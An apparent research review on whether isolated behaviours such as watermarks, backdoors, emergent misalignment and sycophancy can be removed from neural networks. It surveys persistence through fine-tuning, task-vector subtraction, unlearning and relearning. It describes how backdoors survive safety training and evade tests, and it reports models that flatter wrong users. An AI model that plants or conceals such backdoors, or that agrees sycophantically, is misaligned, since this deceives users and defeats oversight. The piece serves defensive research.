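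However, a watermark can be easy to lose even if it shares a neuron with the main task. In their simplest example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is 1 if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1 and 0 otherwise. The watermark is an answer of 1 whenever x₂ = −1, which never happens in ordinary data. Writing R(z) for the larger of z and 0, the network answers 1 if

R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1 > 0.

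On ordinary inputs, this simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1 > 0, which is the correct rule. When x₂ = −1, it simplifies to x₁ > 0, which is true for any ordinary x₁, so the watermark works. The neuron R(x₂ + 2) is active in both cases.

Ablating this neuron by replacing its output with 2.5, its average over ordinary inputs, removes the watermark but, because the neuron is shared, also makes the network wrong on 12.5% of ordinary inputs. Sharing the neuron did not protect the watermark from retraining, however. When Jia and colleagues trained a copy on the network's answers to ordinary inputs, the copy lost the watermark because those answers contain no information about what should happen at x₂ = −1. The copy still followed a rule that is right about 97% of the time.

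To protect it better, Jia and colleagues trained networks to represent watermarked inputs in much the same way as ordinary ones. They subtracted a term from the loss that rewards mixing:

L = L(answers) − κ × mixing, with the mixing added up over layers.

To measure mixing, they compare watermarked examples with ordinary examples of the class that the watermark imitates. For each example, they calculate the share of its neighbours that belong to its own group, giving closer neighbours more weight. They then average −log(share) across the examples. If the groups are far apart, the share is about 1 and the mixing is about 0. If two groups of equal size overlap completely, the share is about 1/2 and the mixing is about 0.69.

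The experiments covered six combinations of data and network. On average, copies gave the secret answer to 38% of inputs with the entangled watermark, compared with 6% for an ordinary watermark. The entangled rate ranged from 66% on handwritten digits to 19% on small photographs. Entanglement lowered the original models' accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, and by about 3 points in the worst case.

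Jia and colleagues also pruned neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activated. On the two datasets they used for this test, accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points before the watermark's success rate dropped below 20%. This supports the idea that separate behaviours are easier to remove, since removing a watermark that shares the main task's features also greatly reduces accuracy. But copies of the model still lost most of the entangled watermark's responses on average, so entanglement made the watermark harder to remove without making it permanent.

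### The angle between a backdoor and the main task

A backdoor is a behaviour trained to appear only when the input contains a trigger. For example, an image classifier might give one fixed answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues compared 14 kinds of backdoor with 12 defences and proposed two properties to explain why some defences fail.

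The first is orthogonality. They average the gradient over a batch of ordinary examples and over a batch of examples with the trigger, then measure the angle between the two averages:

angle = arccos[g(backdoor) · g(main) / (|g(backdoor)| × |g(main)|)].

When the gradients of two tasks are at 90 degrees to each other, a small training step on one task leaves the loss on the other unchanged. The paper treats about 70 degrees as close to orthogonal in large networks.

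The second property is linearity. The researchers identify the neurons most responsible for the backdoor, add noise to their inputs, and measure how well a straight-line relationship predicts the change in their outputs. A score of 1 means a perfect fit. Linearity mainly helps methods that detect backdoors, because a simple boundary can then separate triggered inputs from ordinary ones.

Two tasks that use different parameters always have gradients at right angles, but tasks that share parameters can too. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles although both tasks depend on both parameters. A large angle is therefore a weaker condition than the separation in step 1.

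The table shows results for seven kinds of backdoor in a classifier of small photographs. Before any removal was attempted, each backdoor worked on at least 94% of triggered images. The last column averages the success rates that remained after four removal methods, each applied separately.

| Backdoor | Angle | Linearity | Average success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 79° | 0.99 | 2% |
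| LIRA | 73° | 1.00 | 46% |
| SIG | 72° | 0.77 | 44% |
| WaNet | 65° | 0.82 | 2% |
| Instagram | 62° | 0.82 | 2% |
| Reflection | 61° | 0.88 | 80% |
| Composite | 43° | 0.68 | 83% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that backdoors with low orthogonality or linearity resist removal. The two backdoors that were hardest to remove have the smallest angles, but the other results fit this conclusion less well. LIRA scored high on both properties and still survived two of the four removal methods fairly well, while the Instagram backdoor had almost the same angle as Reflection and was easy to remove. In a traffic-sign classifier, however, the Instagram backdoor kept a success rate of over 70% under two of the methods.

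A comparison that holds the trigger fixed gives clearer evidence. Zhang and colleagues used the same small patch to trigger two versions of a backdoor, one that responded to every class of image and one that responded to only one class. The second had to use some of the same features as the main task. Its angle was about 49 degrees, compared with 79 for the first, while linearity hardly differed. After two of the removal methods, the second version's success rate was between 7% and 50%, compared with about 1% for the first.

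Sharing features with the main task therefore seems to make a backdoor harder to remove. But the angle can't fully explain this, because three versions with nearly the same angle had very different success rates. In later training, however, orthogonality may make a backdoor harder to remove. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, training on ordinary data leaves an orthogonal backdoor unchanged.

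### Subtracting a backdoor from the weights

A behaviour can also be separate from other tasks as a direction in the space of all the weights, even if it changes the same individual weights. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, used this idea to remove backdoors from CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They applied the task vector method that Wu and colleagues used for facts. They fine-tuned a backdoored model a little further on examples with the trigger, which strengthened the backdoor, and then subtracted a multiple of the resulting change in the weights. They used a small set of validation examples to choose how much to subtract.

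In nine combinations of dataset and trigger, subtraction cut the backdoor's success rate from at least 91% to at most 2%. The models kept 95% to 99% of their accuracy on ordinary images. However, these are percentages of total accuracy, and the models could already classify many of the images before the fine-tuning that introduced the backdoor.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one model scored 59.6% before that fine-tuning, 67.2% after it and 63.9% after subtraction, so it lost 44% of what it had gained. Across the nine combinations, the loss ranged from 4% to 44% of the gain. Removing the backdoor took little computation compared with retraining the model, but it also removed some of what the model had learned together with the backdoor.

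Abdelraheem and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor and the main task were separate. They split the total change from fine-tuning into a trigger vector and a remainder, then checked whether each affected only its own kind of input. On ordinary images, this test largely repeats the removal result, because adding the remainder to the pretrained model produces exactly the cleaned model. The test on triggered images is more informative, because the trigger vector has to produce the backdoor without the rest of the fine-tuning. The combined error was low over a wide range of strengths, which supports the claim that the two are separate.

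The same vector could sometimes remove a backdoor from a different model. A vector from the ImageNet model reduced the success rate of the same patch trigger from 99.9% to 0.02% in a model trained on another dataset. It also worked on a third dataset where the trigger produced a different answer, so it did not depend on one answer.

With a different trigger, however, transferring the vector to the third dataset lowered ordinary accuracy from 74.8% to 62.9%. The pretrained model had scored 61.5%, so the vector removed almost all the accuracy gained in fine-tuning. A direction that is nearly separate from useful directions in one model may overlap with them in another.

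Subtraction may reduce accuracy less in larger models. In a test with image captions, it lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 4.8 percentage points in a smaller CLIP model and by 0.5 to 2.2 points in a larger one, depending on the backdoor. Abdelraheem and colleagues note that earlier research also found better separation in the weights of larger models. The two CLIP models differ in other ways too, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

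### Separate but hard to remove

In these experiments, the defender had examples of the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to reconstruct it first, which Abdelraheem and colleagues tried with an existing method. In the larger CLIP model, subtraction then reduced two of the backdoors to about 1% or less and another to 15%.

The method failed to remove the fourth backdoor, BadCLIP, because it could not reconstruct the trigger. When Abdelraheem and colleagues used the real trigger instead, subtraction cut BadCLIP's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.14% and lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points.

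The LACUNA experiments show the same difficulty without a trigger. Boglioni and colleagues confined the personal details to certain weights, and existing methods could hardly find those weights.

A behaviour can also occupy several parts of the network. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, studied backdoors that made language models produce negative or toxic text. In toy models with three layers, replacing the output of any one MLP with its average value removed the backdoor. The backdoor apparently needed all the MLPs to work in sequence.

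The results were less clear in GPT-2 Medium. A classifier gave the model's output an average toxicity score of 0.29 with the trigger in the prompt and 0.03 without it. Averaging out the third layer's MLP lowered the score with the trigger to 0.13, and averaging out the second layer's MLP as well lowered it only to 0.12. Averaging out the first layer's MLP reduced the score to zero, but averaging out modules in that layer also made the model's language incoherent.

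Lamparth and Reuel found that early MLPs mattered most, and that no module in layers 9 to 24 made a significant difference. But a backdoor can end up elsewhere if training cannot change the parameters where it would otherwise be stored. When they froze one MLP while training on data that contained the backdoor, the score was only 0.12 to 0.14, even when the frozen MLP was in layer 13, 16 or 22. This suggests that training spreads a backdoor differently depending on which parameters it can change. Lamparth and Reuel warn that the results may not apply to stronger backdoors or larger models, and a backdoor with a score of 0.29 is fairly weak.

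A behaviour is harder to remove when it is both redundant and concealed. Suppose a network has four independent copies of a behaviour, any one of which is sufficient, and a search has an 80% chance of finding each copy. The search finds all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so the behaviour would usually remain even if every copy were separate from all other tasks and could be deleted without harming them.

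Separation also does not make a behaviour especially vulnerable to random damage. Daras and colleagues' multi-task theorem concerns noise in a layer that tasks share, and if a behaviour uses only a few neurons, random failures may miss all of them.

### Separate by task or by function

Whether separation makes something easy to remove also depends on what exactly someone wants to remove. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, provide a useful distinction. They propose that ordinary training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation", which has two faults:

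- It is fractured if the network uses several disconnected mechanisms for what could be a single function, each in a different context.
- It is entangled if functions that ought to be independent affect one another, such as when changing the hair colour in a generated image also changes the leaves in the background.

The alternative is a "unified factored representation", with one mechanism for each function and no interference between functions. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a network that uses one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics. These mechanisms are separated by task, although they perform the same function. If a network instead has a single arithmetic mechanism, kept apart from its other abilities, that mechanism is separated by function.

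| Arrangement | Removing arithmetic from physics only | Removing all arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism for each subject | One cut, with no effect on calculus | Every mechanism has to go |
| One mechanism for both subjects | The cut also harms calculus | One cut |

The argument for fragility applies to the first row if the behaviour being removed is narrow, such as the response to one trigger, but the same arrangement helps a general ability survive. An ablation test that uses only physics questions would find one mechanism. Removing it would appear to eliminate the ability, which would still be present on calculus questions.

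Language models may have this problem with facts. When Elhelo and colleagues removed the components that a model relied on to answer a question about official languages in one format, its answers in other formats hardly changed. A developer who tested only the first format could conclude that the fact had been removed from the model.

A fractured ability may consist of several mechanisms, each entangled with something useful. The developer would then have to remove every mechanism, and each removal would do some damage to the rest of the network. The assumption in step 1 of the argument, that nothing else uses the behaviour's parameters, rules out this case.

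Kumar and colleagues' own evidence comes from networks much simpler than language models. Each network generates a single image by calculating the colour at every position, so the researchers could also draw the activity of every hidden neuron as a picture. They took networks from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and trained conventional networks to produce the same images.

Both kinds of network could produce the same picture of a skull, but their neurons played different roles in producing it. The conventional network's representation was fractured and entangled, while the evolved network's was nearly unified and factored. Varying the weights confirmed the difference, because changing one underlying concept at a time was much easier in the evolved networks.

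This is good evidence that networks with the same behaviour can be organised in very different ways, so we cannot tell from performance alone how easy a behaviour is to remove. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models have the same faults. They also stress that not every network trained by gradient descent need have these faults, and that other training methods may produce them too.

### Why fine-tuning prefers a broad solution

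Fine-tuning can also work against separation by task. In emergent misalignment, for example, narrow training data produces broad misbehaviour. Turner and Soligo investigated why in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* by training a language model to give bad advice only about medicine.

Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples made the model give bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects did not confine the bad behaviour to medical questions. The model still became broadly misaligned when one sixth of the data was bad advice. When only one twelfth was, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

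They succeeded by directly penalising changes on other subjects:

L = loss(bad medical advice) + λ × KL(other subjects),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The best narrow models gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to general questions. With a smaller λ, some models only appeared narrow. Scaling up the change from fine-tuning made them broadly misaligned, so the broad behaviour was dormant.

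Turner and Soligo then compared narrow and broad solutions on two properties, using three small additions to the model: a single vector and two sizes of LoRA adapter.

**Efficiency** is how much a solution lowers the training loss for a given size of parameter change. It was measured by multiplying the learned parameters by a range of factors and calculating the loss at each size. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger change to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the broad solutions' lowest loss.

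**Stability** is how well a solution withstands noise. They replaced the learned parameters x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) × x + ε × y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y has the same length as x, the total length stays the same. For example, ε = 0.6 keeps 80% of the original and adds 60% of the noise, and 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. At any given ε, the loss rose faster for narrow solutions than for broad ones.

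As another test of stability, they removed the KL penalty from models that had learned the narrow solution and continued training on the medical data. The models became broadly misaligned. Because the broad solution also produces bad medical advice, the models kept the behaviour they had learned, but it was no longer confined to medicine.

The narrow solution is thus more fragile under random noise, and its separation from other subjects is fragile under further training. This does not show that it would be easier to remove deliberately. "Narrow" here means that only questions on certain subjects bring out the bad advice, and Turner and Soligo did not test whether the narrow solution uses parameters that other tasks do not use.

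In the discussion below the post, a member of the team suggests why the broad solution has a lower loss. A narrow model has to decide whether each question is medical, and the loss heavily penalises rare mistakes. Suppose the narrow model gives a probability of 0.9 to the bad answer 95% of the time, but mistakes the other 5% of questions for non-medical ones and gives it 0.001. Its average loss is

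−0.95 × ln 0.9 − 0.05 × ln 0.001 = 0.45.

A broad model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.7 has a loss of only 0.36. Another participant doubted this explanation because language models are very good at recognising medical questions. A third pointed to the training data, which another model had written from a short instruction to be subtly misaligned. Following that instruction everywhere could be simpler to learn than following it for only one subject.

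Later experiments partly support the idea that training favours broad solutions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that kept the model better aligned on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss.

But Soligo and colleagues caution that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they have not tested whether the measures can predict how a model will generalise. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that emergent misalignment is sensitive to minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in the length of the answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

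## Does further training remove a behaviour that other tasks do not use?

If the parameters of a behaviour kept apart from the rest of a network do not affect the loss on new data, the gradient of that loss will not change them. So the behaviour will not necessarily wear away as the network learns other things, even if, as the fragility argument holds, no other task's training maintains it.

### Why new training can leave a behaviour alone

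Suppose a neuron responds only to a trigger and adds v·R(w·x − 1) to the network's output, where R(z) is again the larger of z and 0. On ordinary inputs, w·x stays below 1, so both R and its slope R′ are zero. If e is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, the gradients are

∂L/∂v = e × R(w·x − 1) = 0
∂L/∂w = e × v × R′(w·x − 1) × x = 0.

However wrong the network is on ordinary inputs, gradient descent changes neither v nor w.

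According to *Fine-Pruning* (2018), fine-tuning often fails to remove backdoors because clean data hardly activates the backdoor's neurons, so their gradients are close to zero. *BAN* (2024) gives the same reason and adds noise during fine-tuning to activate those neurons. In *PBP* (2024), a study of malware classifiers, fine-tuning on clean data often led back to the backdoored function. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) used all available clean data, to rule out a shortage of examples, and still found that models often stayed in a "backdoor region" of parameter space.

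Weight decay can shrink an inactive neuron's weights, but slowly. It multiplies each weight by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, a weight loses about 3% of its size in 3,000 steps and takes about 69,000 steps to halve.

Changes elsewhere in the network can remove the behaviour faster. In a deep network, x comes from earlier layers that other tasks also use. Suppose the trigger originally produces w·x = 1.2. If new training changes the earlier layers so that the trigger produces only 0.9, the neuron does not activate and the behaviour disappears, even though v and w have not changed. If later training raises the value to 1.1, the behaviour returns.

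The argument is also weaker when gradients are small but not zero, because under AdamW, small but consistent gradients can still move a parameter a long way. Some backdoors are also not isolated. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) showed that after changes to settings such as the learning rate or batch size, clean inputs could activate the backdoor's neurons too.

### Backdoors in language models

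*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test in language models, found that backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which looks for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better, according to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026).

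An informal replication in 2026 had mixed results. It used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and a harmless backdoor that made them repeat a hostile phrase. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions with either normal helpful answers or pirate-style answers. The table's third column shows whether the backdoor's training data came from a model that had reasoned before answering.

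| Model | Optimiser for the backdoor | Data from reasoning | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | Adam | No | Still there | Gone |
| 70B | SOAP | Yes | Still there | Gone |
| 8B | Adam | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | Adam | No | Still there | Still there |

*Sleeper Agents* found that training on data from reasoning made backdoors more persistent, but the replication found the opposite. It also found that ordinary helpful training could remove the backdoors from three sets of models that other people had trained. Persistence therefore seems to depend on details of training that researchers don't yet understand, so whether a backdoor survives in one model doesn't reliably predict whether it will survive in another.

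The learning rate also affected how quickly later training removed the backdoor. Pirate training removed it from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at one rate, but needed more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate. The higher rates also lowered the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

The pirate training data never included the trigger. The researchers suspect that the training worked because the pirate style spread to all inputs, including those with the trigger, and replaced the hostile phrase. The backdoor returned when they trained the models to speak normally again, so pirate training had only suppressed it.

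In several runs with helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared or weakened sharply, then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this. One possible cause is changes in shared layers, as in the neuron example. Training on ordinary inputs does not directly train the response to the trigger, so that response may strengthen or weaken. Someone who tested the model while the backdoor was temporarily absent could wrongly conclude that it had been removed.

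Longer training on realistic tasks can greatly weaken a backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied models that fix software problems by editing and running code. Each model had a backdoor that worked in 100% of triggered tests. They fine-tuned the models for 3,000 steps on clean examples of successful work and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving problems.

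| Model | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The decline during fine-tuning was not steady, and further fine-tuning of the 7B model on the same data did not remove the backdoor. With the trigger in a different position, the backdoor's success rate in the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. But each figure comes from 100 tests, so chance could explain the increase. Zhan and colleagues say it is unclear whether such increases would recur.

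They explain the effect of fine-tuning by looking at a single training step. If g(clean) and g(backdoor) are the gradients of the two losses, a small step on clean data changes the backdoor's loss by about

−η × g(backdoor) · g(clean).

If the dot product is negative, the backdoor's loss rises and the backdoor weakens. A dot product of zero is the orthogonal case from the previous section. The clean examples here involved the same kind of work as the triggered tests, so they probably shared many features. That would give fine-tuning more opportunity to affect the backdoor than training on unrelated text would.

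*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that a backdoor learned in pretraining could also survive a full sequence of later training on clean data in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters.

### Unlearning one backdoor can suppress others

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) directly compared ordinary training with training aimed at a backdoor, using six language models with up to eight backdoors each. A different three-word phrase triggered each backdoor. Two backdoors switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence, and two changed the text to capitals or lower case.

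For each backdoor, a copy of the model was trained to ignore the trigger. In 1% of the training texts, the trigger appeared but the text continued normally. A control copy was trained on similar text without triggers. Each copy trained for 20 large steps, which covered about 84 million tokens. In the control copy, the backdoors stayed as strong as before, so this much training on other text was not enough to remove them.

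Unlearning one backdoor often suppressed others. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ignore the German trigger or either letter-case trigger also suppressed the French backdoor. Training it to ignore one of the fixed-sentence triggers hardly affected the French backdoor, and the fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived when the model unlearned other kinds. In a model that had learned its French and German backdoors in pretraining, unlearning either one removed the other and also weakened the lower-case backdoor, which it had learned in a later stage of training.

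To investigate why, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each unlearning run moved the activations of every attention head and MLP on inputs with a given trigger. This gives each run i a list of average shifts, d(i), with one number per component. The distance between two runs is

distance(i, j) = Σ |d(i) − d(j)|, summed over components.

With two components, shifts of (0.5, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.1) are 0.1 apart, while (0.5, 0.1) and (0, 0.6) are 1.0 apart. For each backdoor, the researchers used the run that unlearned it directly as the reference and measured how far the other runs were from it. Runs closer to the reference kept less of the backdoor. In the Llama and Qwen models, the average rank correlation between distance and the backdoor's remaining success was between 0.88 and 0.95. Success usually stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

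These results are consistent with the backdoors sharing components but do not establish this. Two models that do not respond to the French trigger may have similar activations for that reason alone, so a small distance could be a result of suppression rather than its cause. The measure also records how far a component's activations move but not in which direction, so opposite changes could give the same value. Ablating the same components for several backdoors would be a stronger test.

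Bouger and colleagues acknowledge another limit. All their triggers consist of three uncommon words, so the models may have learned to ignore that pattern in general. Even so, the results make it less likely that each backdoor is stored in its own isolated part of the model. The team also cites earlier work that found the pretrained backdoors' triggers mostly activated attention heads that already helped determine the output language.

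Huang and colleagues tested more varied triggers, including place names, languages and formal writing, in a model with 8 billion parameters. They considered a defender who does not know the original trigger. The defender trains a second, known backdoor into the model and then makes the model unlearn it, hoping to remove the first as well.

Across 115 experiments, adding a second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The others persisted, weakened or changed so that the old trigger set off the new response. Unlearning the second backdoor then removed most of the original backdoors that remained, and the original's success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. When backdoors had been trained together, adding another erased only about 36% of them.

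When an old trigger sets off a new response, the network must still recognise the trigger. Recognition and response can therefore be separate, so further training may remove one but not the other. In one case that Huang and colleagues examined, the model gave normal answers again, but traces of the original trigger remained in its middle layers.

### Behind a prompt or trained away

In a small informal experiment from July 2026, researchers compared two ways of reducing an unwanted behaviour and then tried to bring it back. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on conversations in which a user answered an arithmetic question correctly and the assistant praised the answer. Afterwards, when users were wrong, the model agreed with them 52% of the time.

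The first remedy, inoculation prompting, added an instruction to the training examples that told the model to agree whether or not the user was right. The researchers left this instruction out during testing. The second remedy, counterfactual reflection training, trained the model that already agreed too much on written reflections about what mattered in the conversation.

| Measure | Inoculation prompting | Reflection training |
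|---|---|---|
| Agrees with wrong users | 5% | 2% |
| Disputes correct users | 15% | 54% |
| Agrees with wrong users when told always to agree (separate test) | 97%, up from 12% | 37%, up from 0% |
| Agrees after researchers add an "agreement" direction | 46%, up from 0% | 4%, up from 0% |

Both models rarely agreed with users who were wrong, but the behaviour was much easier to restore in the model trained with inoculation prompting. Part of the increase under the instruction may come from the model simply following the instruction. Adding the direction is a better test, because it left an untrained model's rate of agreement near 1%. Inoculation prompting seems to have left the model able to produce the behaviour under a particular condition, while reflection training changed the model more broadly and with worse side effects. The untrained model disputed correct users only 13% of the time.

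The experiment used one model, one random seed and one artificial task, so it cannot show how general the difference is. The two methods also had different starting points, since one limited the behaviour while the model was learning it and the other was meant to repair it afterwards.

### Dormant or deleted?

To tell whether a behaviour that returns was dormant, researchers need to compare the network with one that never learned the behaviour. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) could make this comparison in *From Dormant to Deleted* because their image classifiers were small enough to retrain from scratch.

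In one experiment, the classifier had to forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. The researchers chose unusual pictures because a classifier can label typical ones correctly without having been trained on them. They then fine-tuned the classifier only on the images it was meant to keep.

After several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten images was around 50%, close to that of a network retrained without them. Fine-tuning on the kept images then raised the unlearned networks' accuracy to nearly 100%, while the retrained network stayed at about 50%. Since the retrained network did not improve, the kept images could not have taught the unlearned networks to recognise the forgotten ones, so those networks must still have contained the information in a dormant form.

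One possible explanation is that unlearning had changed parameters the kept images also used. Suppose the loss on kept data is (q − 1)² and the network recognises a forgotten picture when p + q is greater than 1.5. Both parameters start at 1. There are two ways to make the network forget:

- Lower q to 0.4. The sum falls to 1.4 and the network forgets, but training on kept data returns q to 1 and recognition comes back.
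- Lower p to 0.4. The sum is again 1.4, but the kept data has no gradient for p, so recognition does not return.

If this explanation is right, training on other tasks does not weaken a behaviour that has its own parameters, but it also does not restore the behaviour once someone has deleted those parameters. A behaviour that shares parameters with other tasks may be easier to disturb, but later training on those tasks may also restore it. This could be why retraining on one skill often restored part of another in the sparse parity networks.

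Siddiqui and colleagues also tested whether ordinary fine-tuning on the kept images would make the network forget the others. It failed without a penalty on the weights, as the zero-gradient argument predicts. Adding weight decay worked better and made the network more resistant to relearning. In general, the methods that moved the weights furthest from their original values were the most resistant. One of the best added random noise to all the weights and then fine-tuned on the kept images. The noise damages everything, but fine-tuning repairs only what the kept images need. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

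However, the distance that parameters move does not always predict whether a change will last. In the example above, both changes move one parameter by 0.6, but only the second lasts. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same point about language models and argues that a robust change should be concentrated in the weights that matter for the forgotten material and avoid those that matter for other material.

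### Why a low rate is not enough

Several experiments on language models confirm that performance just after unlearning does not show how easily the knowledge will return. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, modest retraining raised accuracy on forgotten biology and cybersecurity questions by 27 percentage points after unlearning with RMU and by 30 after unlearning with a variant of it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared two unlearning methods at points where the resulting models had almost the same accuracy on the forgotten material and similar general performance. After retraining, the models from one method consistently recovered less than those from the other.

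Models do not always recover forgotten behaviours after further training. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model that had forgotten five topics still answered only 9 of 60 questions on three of them after 1,000 steps of retraining on the other two. *UNO* (2025) found that generative models' resistance to recovery depended strongly on the dataset. On handwritten digits, the models recovered the forgotten digit less than a model retrained without it did.

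A low rate can mean that the test missed the behaviour. If a behaviour appears in 3% of responses, there is about a 5% chance that 100 independent tests will all miss it (0.97¹⁰⁰). The problem is worse when the behaviour depends on a rare trigger. The models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* almost never showed the backdoor's behaviour on ordinary prompts, so testing them without the trigger would probably miss it.

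A behaviour can also seem to be gone because of how researchers score it. One informal study re-examined an attempt to remove a backdoor that made Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse every triggered request with the same sentence. Subtracting a direction from the model's activations removed about 95% of the backdoor's effect by the standard measure, which checks for that exact sentence. But in the layer where the method seemed to work best, about 70% of the answers were a slightly shorter version of the same refusal. Even in the layer that gave the most good answers, only 30% were good, compared with an expected 66% for a model without the backdoor.
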